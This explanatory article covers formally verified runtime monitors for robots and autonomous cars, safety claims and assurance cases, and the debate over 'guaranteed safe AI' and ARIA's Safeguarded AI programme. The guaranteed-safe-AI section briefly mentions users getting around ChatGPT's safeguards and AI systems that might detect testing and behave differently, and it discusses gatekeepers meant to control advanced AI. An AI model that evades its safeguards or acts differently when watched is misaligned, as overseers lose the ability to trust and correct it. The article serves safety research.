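Because every step in deriving the monitor is a proof step, the monitor comes with a proof that it matches the model. If the monitor evaluates to true, the model allows the current command, and the original safety proof shows that every command the model allows preserves the invariant. An earlier version of ModelPlex simplified its monitors with unverified tools and then had to prove them correct again. The 2016 version carries out every step inside KeYmaera X.

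Mitsch and colleagues derived a monitor for the ground robot from the passive-safety model. Its condition for accelerating is

`a⁺ = A ∧ r⁺ ≠ 0 ∧ ω⁺·r⁺ = s ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ s⁺ = s`

`∧ distance⁺ > s²/2b + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))`

A plus sign marks a value after the driving software decides, and distance⁺ is the distance to the newly measured obstacle. The first line requires full acceleration along an arc, with a turning rate that fits the current speed. For example, at 1 m/s on an arc of radius 0.5 m, the turning rate must be 2 radians per second. The software also mustn't overwrite the robot's position, direction or speed, since only motion can change those. The second line is the passive-safety distance, 1.06 m for the example robot at 1 m/s.

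Otherwise, the robot may brake fully at any distance, or stay where it is if it has stopped. In all three cases, the monitor also fails if an obstacle's measured speed exceeds V.

A monitor has the same simplifications as its model. This model allows only full acceleration, full braking and standing still, so the monitor rejects a robot that coasts at 1 m/s through an empty hall. A developer who wants smooth driving has to derive the monitor from the refined theorem, which allows any acceleration within the robot's limits.

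### Checking motion as well as commands

The ground-robot condition is a controller monitor, which checks what the software commands. A model monitor also checks whether the observed motion fits the differential equations. If the example robot brakes from 1 m/s at 2 m/s², its speed should be 0.8 m/s after 0.1 s. If the measured speed is 0.9 m/s, no run of the model matches it, and the check fails.

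If the proof allows for weak brakes, the monitor has to allow for them too. The robot can't measure braking strength directly, so the 2018 version accepts a reading if some permitted strength would explain it. If the brakes may deliver as little as half their nominal strength, the monitor accepts any speed from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s and rejects 0.95 m/s.

For either monitor, the developer has to include every variable that the model allows to change. For the ground robot, these are its position, speed, direction, acceleration, turning rate and radius, and the obstacle's position and velocity. The time between consecutive checks must not exceed ε.

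The two monitors give different guarantees when their checks fail. A controller monitor rejects a bad command before it has any effect. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the invariant continues to hold if the fallback then chooses a command the model allows. A model monitor's check can fail only after the robot has moved in an unexpected way. For this case, they proved that the robot would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted when the deviation began and the motion had then followed the model. According to the 2016 study, the fallback is provably safe only if the deviation has a known bound, and is otherwise a best effort.

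### The waypoint safety net

In the 2019 waypoint-following study, Bohrer and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor in the simulator AirSim. Their model allows a car to stray from the arc to its next waypoint by up to a given tolerance. The controller monitor first checks that the chosen arc leads to the waypoint within that tolerance, and that the permitted speed range is wide enough that the car's speed cannot cross it in one control cycle.

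It then checks the acceleration. If a car on a straight road is faster than the waypoint's speed limit v_max, it needs

`distance ≥ vε + aε²/2 + ((v + aε)² − v_max²)/2b + tolerance`

This calculation is the same as the ground robot's, except that the car brakes to v_max instead of to a stop. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a waypoint with a limit of 5 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², makes a control decision every 0.1 s and has a tolerance of 1 m. It may hold its speed only if the waypoint is at least 9.5 m away. It needs more distance on a bend, because the inner edge of the widened path is shorter than the outer edge. If the bend has a radius of 10 m, the car needs 11.3 m. A similar condition requires a slow car to speed up in time to reach a minimum speed.

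When a check fails, the fallback brakes at full strength. The proofs needed 279 manual interactions for safety and 589 for reaching the goal, but a developer can reuse them for any vehicle that fits the model. The proofs assume perfect sensing, and so did the test, since AirSim doesn't explicitly simulate sensor errors. On a real car, a 0.5 m position error would use up half of the 1 m tolerance.

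Bohrer and colleagues tested four automatic controllers and compared them with amateur human drivers. One controller switched between hard left and hard right. The other three steered more smoothly, correcting more when the error was larger. The table leaves out one smooth controller of intermediate speed.

| Track and driver | Average speed | Command checks failed | Motion checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
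| Rectangle, hard left or right | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| Rectangle, slow smooth | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Rectangle, fast smooth | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| Rectangle, human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, hard left or right | 3.8 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Tight turns, slow smooth | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns, fast smooth | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns, human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
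| Wide curves, hard left or right | Did not finish | – | – |
| Wide curves, slow smooth | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide curves, fast smooth | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide curves, human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The motion checks failed far more often than the command checks because AirSim's physics is more detailed than the model's. The smooth controllers failed the motion checks more often at higher speed, and in the tight turns, driving 19% faster almost tripled the failures. Rough steering had an even larger effect. The controller that switched between extremes was the slowest, but it still failed over four times as often as the slow smooth one.

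Bohrer and colleagues' conclusion that the formal guarantees apply most of the time is fair for smooth controllers on the two slower tracks. On the wide curves, where the car averaged 29.5 m/s (about 106 km/h), its motion did not fit the equations in two out of three checks. No run violated the safety requirement, but at that speed the main evidence for safety is the simulation, because the theorem usually did not apply. The reported rates probably count failed checks rather than interventions, since a car that braked fully in two thirds of its control cycles could hardly average that speed.

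### Autoware in two simulators

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies an adapted version of this model to Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars that runs on ROS 2. Autoware's planner produces a path as a series of waypoints, and a program called the trajectory follower turns them into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii studied one configuration, which steers along the arc from the car to a point ahead on the path and controls speed separately.

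Ishii proved the safety and liveness of the simpler model and then checked whether Autoware's commands fitted it, without verifying Autoware's code. The 2019 proofs relied on features that newer versions of KeYmaera X lack, so Ishii proved the theorems again. Autoware keeps switching to new waypoints, while the model follows a single one, so the checks had to show that these switches didn't take the car outside the model.

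Both simulators ran the same 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. In each task, the car started at rest, drove to a goal and stopped. One simulator moves the car according to the kinematic bicycle model, which matches the equations in the proof. The other, AWSIM, uses a game engine's physics. Ishii recorded the drives and divided them into overlapping windows. A new window started at every 50th control step and ended when the car reached the waypoint that was its target when the window began. This produced about 2,700 windows in the bicycle-model simulator and 2,000 in AWSIM.

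In the main comparison, a car counted as reaching its target if it came within 0.2 m of the waypoint and its speed was within 0.8 m/s of the planned speed.

| Outcome of a window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
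| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Didn't meet the proof's starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No window that met every condition missed its target, at any tolerance Ishii tried. The liveness theorem proves only that the car *can* reach the waypoint, so this result is useful evidence about Autoware's choices. The evidence is weaker than the number of windows suggests, because windows overlap and Ishii excluded those that ended before the car had covered the whole way to its target. That exclusion could hide cases where the car stopped short. If each of the 156 recorded tasks in the simple simulator counts as one independent trial, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 3% of such tasks contain a failure of this kind.

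The proof did not cover about 16% of the windows in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. One cause was acceleration, which sometimes reached 2.5 m/s², above the model's limit of 1.5 m/s². Drives also tended to fail on curves with a radius below 5 m, and Ishii has not yet identified why.

The share of windows that met every condition and reached the target fell sharply under stricter tolerances. When the car had to come within 5 cm of the waypoint, the share was 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. A developer who reports such a share should therefore also state the tolerance.

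Planning or control failures left 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM without a recording. Ishii reasonably argues that leaving them out doesn't affect the comparison of monitor and outcome, but they still count as uncovered when measuring how much of Autoware's driving the proof covers. These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The original counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failed, presumably because of a fault in running the experiments, which Ishii then repeated.

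All checks took place after the drives, so no fallback intervened, and the study used no physical car. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, following ModelPlex's approach, so it has no proof of its own. It checks commands and whether the car stays near its arc, but doesn't directly compare changes in speed with the equations. The property is path following, and collision avoidance remains future work. Even so, the study tested a proved model against a complete driving package, which the 2019 study did not do.

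### Readings the monitor shares with the controller

A monitor usually reads the same sensors as the controller it supervises, so obstacles the sensors miss and consistent measurement errors affect both. Suppose a technician fits wheels that are 10% larger without changing the robot's settings. When the wheel sensors report 1 m/s, the robot is driving at 1.1 m/s. The monitor allows the robot to accelerate with 1.06 m of room, although the robot now needs 1.18 m.

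An independent sensor can reveal such errors. Mitsch and Platzer suggest combining several sensors so that faults and outliers stand out. The sensors have to fail for different reasons. A second wheel sensor would repeat the mistake about the wheel size, but a laser that measures how fast the walls go by would not. When two sensors disagree, the monitor has no way to determine which is right, so it should use the reading that implies more danger.

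The monitors for partial observation described earlier can detect slow drift even with a single sensor, as long as the sensor's error stays within its bound.

### Alarms that come too late

On the wet patch from the earlier example, the robot is 0.30 m from a wall at 1 m/s and its brakes deliver only 1 m/s². After 0.1 s of braking, a model monitor would detect a speed of 0.9 m/s instead of the 0.8 m/s the model predicts, and raise an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it still hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

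Monitoring helps more with the child who runs towards the robot at 3 m/s. If the monitor measures this speed when the child is 1.06 m away, and the robot brakes at once instead of accelerating first, the robot is moving at about 0.4 m/s when they collide, rather than almost 0.8 m/s. If the sensors measure the speed from 2.5 m away, the robot can stop before the child reaches it. A monitor for people therefore needs a long enough sensor range as well as the right formula.

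An earlier threshold would protect against bad brakes. If the monitor had used b = 1 m/s² from the start, the robot would have kept at least 0.50 m clear of the wall and could have stopped on the wet patch. A robot could also measure its braking at every ordinary stop and lower b when its braking gets worse, but this wouldn't reveal a wet patch it hasn't reached yet.

### When braking is not safe

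People must also trust the fallback, which depends on working hardware. If the brake cable has snapped, the monitor's order to brake fully has no effect. Mitsch and colleagues mention cutting the robot's power as another fail-safe action, but that helps only if the robot stops without power. A drone would fall. On the wheelchair ramp, a robot with electric brakes would start to roll and reach 1.6 m/s after two seconds. A brake that a spring closes when the power fails would prevent the robot from rolling.

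Full braking can also make things worse in a bend, where the tyres need some of their grip for turning. A car at 29.5 m/s on a curve with a radius of 150 m needs 5.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the road provides 6.9 m/s² in total, only 3.7 m/s² remains for braking, and a fallback that brakes harder can make the car slide. In the AirSim tests, motion checks failed most often on the fast, wide curves, where such a fallback would be riskiest.

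Even a perfect stop can leave the robot in a fire exit, between closing lift doors or on a level crossing. Neither passive safety nor passive friendly safety rules this out. Before the robot enters such a place, the planner has to make sure the robot can drive all the way through. The developer also needs a fallback that moves the robot out of the area before stopping it.

### The cost of false alarms

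False alarms, like phantom obstacles, leave the robot safe but less useful. In their 2018 simulations, Mitsch and Platzer measured how often monitors for inexact sensors accepted harmless steps. The monitors accepted 98% of harmless steps for a train, 93% for a water tank and 81% for an aircraft, and raised false alarms on the rest. The aircraft figure comes from only five short runs. The water tank monitor also missed real violations, which made up 6% of the steps it accepted.

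In Ishii's study, the windows that broke a condition but still reached their target were in effect false alarms. They made up just over 1% of windows in both simulators, or roughly one for every five or six drives. A fallback would also have had to act in the other uncovered windows, for a total of about three interruptions per drive, although overlapping windows may count the same event more than once.

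Earlier thresholds cause more interruptions and, like the hospital's wet-floor limits, lower the robot's speed. A developer can reduce these effects by using two thresholds, so that the robot slows down at the cautious one and brakes fully only at the one from the proof. The safety theorem still covers a robot that slows down early, as long as the model allows intermediate accelerations. Staff also have less reason to switch off the monitor, because it stops the robot less often.

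## Stating a safety claim with its assumptions and evidence

A hospital manager who reads "the controller is verified" can't check whether the corridor robot is safe. The sentence doesn't name a property, a place, any assumptions or a version of the software. For the example robot, a claim that someone could check might look like this:

> On dry floors in the corridors marked on the attached plan, the robot running software version 4.2 never touches a person or object while moving. A KeYmaera X theorem on passive safety establishes this for A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², ε = 0.1 s and V = 3 m/s, provided the assumptions in the table hold.

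V is 3 m/s because most people walk faster than 1 m/s. The claim includes the software version because an update can change the code, the reaction time or the perception network without changing the theorem.

| Assumption | Place in the theorem | Evidence | Sign of a violation | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | b, in the safe distance and the braking equation | Measured stops with the heaviest load on every permitted floor | The robot slows less than the model predicts | The robot is already braking and may stop too late |
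| A new reading affects the brakes within 0.1 s | ε, in the evolution domain | Longest measured delay from reading to braking | A reading is too old, or a separate timer runs out | The timer cuts the power and a spring closes the brake |
| The sensors detect every obstacle and report its true position | o, in the distance test | Drives past known obstacles, including glass doors | A different kind of sensor detects the obstacle; otherwise none | The robot brakes if the sensors disagree; otherwise it may hit the obstacle at full speed |
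| Nobody moves faster than 3 m/s | V, in the safe distance and the test on obstacles | Timing people in the corridors, including children | The measured speed of a person exceeds 3 m/s | The robot brakes but may still be moving when the person reaches it |
| The program issues only commands the proved controller allows | The controller, including `safe` | A monitor derived from the model, and a verified compiler | The monitor rejects a command | The robot brakes fully |
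| The robot starts at rest, clear of obstacles | The assumptions before the loop | A check by staff at switch-on | The sensors report motion or contact | The brake stays closed |

In the third row, the developer also has to enter the largest possible position error. Missed obstacles are the most worrying entry in the table, because there may be no sign of the violation before the robot hits something.

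### Adding up the rows

The theorem rules out a collision while all the assumptions hold, so a collision of that kind requires at least one assumption to be violated. The probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of the individual violations (the union bound), so that sum also limits the probability of such a collision.

Suppose the brakes are too weak in 1 of 100,000 hours of driving, the delay is too long in 1 of 100,000, and the sensors miss an obstacle in 1 of 1,000. These rates are invented for illustration and do not describe any real robot. The sum is

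`0.00001 + 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00102`

or about 1 in 980 hours. Perception accounts for 98% of it. If better brakes and a faster computer removed the two smaller rates entirely, the bound would improve only to 1 in 1,000 hours. A stricter proof of the controller would not change any of the three rates. Halving the rate of missed obstacles, on the other hand, would improve the bound to about 1 in 1,920 hours.

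The union bound holds even if the violations have a common cause, such as a failing battery that weakens the brakes and slows the computer. It may then count an hour with two violations twice, which makes the bound more conservative. The true collision rate is probably lower than the bound because many missed obstacles aren't in the robot's way.

Multiplying failure probabilities can understate the risk when failures are correlated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two redundant components that each fail with probability 1/n. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 1/n². A laser and a camera that each miss 1 obstacle in 100 would then both miss only 1 in 10,000. But both sensors can miss glass doors, and if every miss is a glass door that neither detects, they still both miss 1 obstacle in 100.

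The sum must also include every row that can fail. If someone runs faster than 3 m/s in 1 of 200 hours, another invented rate, the bound worsens to about 1 in 166 hours. A developer without a figure for a row should state that there is no overall bound, rather than leave the row out.

### What a run without failures is worth

Developers often support a claimed failure rate by reporting trials with no failures. By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is a shortcut for the calculation behind the 459 simulated scenarios, which used 99% confidence. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

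To support the invented rate of one missed obstacle in 1,000 hours, the robot needs 3,000 hours without a miss, or about a year at eight hours a day. Someone also has to check the recordings, because the robot can miss an obstacle without hitting it. The rate for the brakes would require 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of driving day and night. A developer can't establish that rate from one robot's test drives and has to rely on a large fleet, or on component tests and a second brake.

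Dalrymple and colleagues describe a driverless car that completes a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" has to be taken literally, because a car with exactly that rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record supports only an upper bound of about three failures per million miles. They add that even this bound may stop holding if other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them.

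Counting each video frame as a separate trial makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. At ten images a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images. If a detector makes no mistakes on them, the rule of three (3/n) seems to give an error rate of at most 1 in 12,000. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so their results aren't independent. If the robot passed only 20 different obstacles in that hour, there were at most 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 14% of obstacles. (The rule of three gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.) Driving past the same 20 obstacles the next day adds little, unless the lighting or the robot's path has changed.

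### Assurance cases and two standards

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim like the one about the corridors, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It also records reasons for doubt and how the developer has dealt with them. For the robot, the KeYmaera X proof supports the step from the assumptions to safe motion, but each row of the table needs its own argument. Researchers are now also debating assurance cases for the most capable AI models, for example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

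UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, calls for developers of autonomous vehicles and similar products to produce a safety case. The standard lists many hazards and topics that the case has to address, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or require any particular technology. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for measurements in everyday use that would show whether the case's assumptions are wrong. For the hospital robot, one such measurement could be how often people move faster than 3 m/s.

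The current edition of ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by road vehicles in which nothing is broken. When a camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, for example, every part may be working as designed. Under the standard, developers are expected to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for unknown ones. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep watching for new problems after the vehicle is on the road. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty parts.

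Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 requires a formal proof. A developer who has one can use it as evidence, but the standards also require work on the proof's assumptions. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to a hospital robot, but its method suits the row about missed obstacles well.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from robots to powerful AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call the approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

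- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the robot's proof, the plant is the world model, the property S is the specification and KeYmaera X is the verifier. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. For an AI system that gives medical or political advice, that means modeling far more than the motion of a robot.

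Their main argument is that tests can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker will search for the inputs that the testers missed, and an AI system might even detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They also point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced this to less than 0.4%. The comparison supports using models, but bridge engineers achieved the improvement through calculations, safety margins and inspections, without proving that a bridge cannot fall.

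Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, no model, to level 5, a specification that holds in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4, the model is proven to include everything the laws of physics allow. They place hand-written models at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the ground-robot model, which leaves out slopes and tyre slip. Level 3 is a better fit because people can check the model's few equations.

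Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only way to guarantee control of an AI more capable than people, because even a very intelligent AI can't do something that is provably impossible. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware in drones, robots or laboratory machines carries out an action only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. The AI can supply the proof itself, because checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it.

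One proposed example is an aircraft designed not to fly into buildings. The hardware could check each command against a map, and a proof could show that the hardware never lets a forbidden command through. If the map lacks a new tower, or someone feeds the aircraft a false position, the aircraft could still hit a building without violating the contract.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both papers, argues, much as Fetzer does, that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world. He also gives practical reasons to doubt that better models will close the gap soon. Driverless cars are a much easier case than most AI threats, yet despite years of investment none comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash. Engineers verified the design of a landing computer for the Mars rover Perseverance, but not the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software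 accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions for a detailed model of a human body or brain. Even with a correct proof, a buyer has to check whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. A technician who fits larger wheels to the example robot creates a mismatch without any bad intent.

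In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, saying that the necessary models are far beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software but says this cannot replace other work on AI safety.

### The replies

Some of the disagreement is about what the proposal would guarantee. Dickson thinks its supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so the guarantee may be a limit on the risk. The reply is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro write about AI systems that provably "never" lie or escape.

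Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that can really happen. A model that only limits a temperature to less than 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Similarly, the ground-robot theorem assumes that people move no faster than V but doesn't predict where they will go.

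A comment under Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both feasible and useful. They are clearly feasible for a wheeled robot in a corridor, although a model that is too cautious may keep the robot from moving. Nobody has proposed limits on how an argument can affect a person's mind that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann herself excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. She considers the approach best for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

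She also relies on runtime monitors that switch to a more cautious controller when observations don't fit the model. The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks some of its conditions, as the table for the robot shows. According to the same comment, monitors would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That doesn't follow when the guarantee is conditional, but the objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name if it leaves those conditions out.

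Ammann's example of a good approximate model comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. Its developers trained it in a simulator that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three additional springs, and it learned to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's success is therefore evidence that simple models can be good enough for training a robot to play well, but not that they can support a safety guarantee.

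Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most p in each step, however many steps have passed without an error, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With the invented total of 0.00102 an hour, the robot's proof would hold for an eight-hour shift with probability at least 99.2%. For a year of 2,000 hours, the formula guarantees only 13%. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful, because the system can switch to a safe mode if nobody renews the proof in time. That works for a robot that can stop in a corridor, but it doesn't help with harm that appears years later.

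Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would have to understand the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a proof needs a model that includes every relevant course of events, not just one that is right about the course a plan aims for. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the way a machine carries out a command.

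Their more convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone can then test them, as the hospital can test the robot's brakes.

The debate has also narrowed some claims. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described AI systems that would produce biological designs only if these were "provably safe for humans". In a later comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro explained that a board of biosafety experts would list the permitted DNA sequences, and that the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, because the machine compares a sequence with a list instead of predicting its effect on a human body. The proof doesn't cover whether the listed sequences are safe, which depends on the board.

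### What ARIA's programme had shown by 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper. The original plan was to let advanced AI control or advise on things like energy networks and clinical trials through a "gatekeeper", which would pass on only outputs that met a mathematical safety guarantee. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, but let existing projects from the first round finish.

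In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to build specialized ones. He also expected quicker results from information technology than from physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million for machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. The plan puts cybersecurity first, with physical systems to follow as the tools mature, and lists robots that work around people as a possible application.

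The programme has therefore moved away from the test that would have done most to settle the dispute, though these reasons don't suggest that ARIA found guarantees for physical systems impossible. ARIA had written that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. The project it highlights from the first round is about the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems, so the project is preparing for a demonstration and doesn't yet provide evidence that a guarantee holds in practice.

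The evidence is better for software security. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including on a helicopter. This shows that proofs can help protect a physical machine from intruders, but not that the helicopter flies safely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a call for proposals, opened in September 2026, for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each system.

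The revised plan also treats part of Dickson's criticism as an open problem. Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. She expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.
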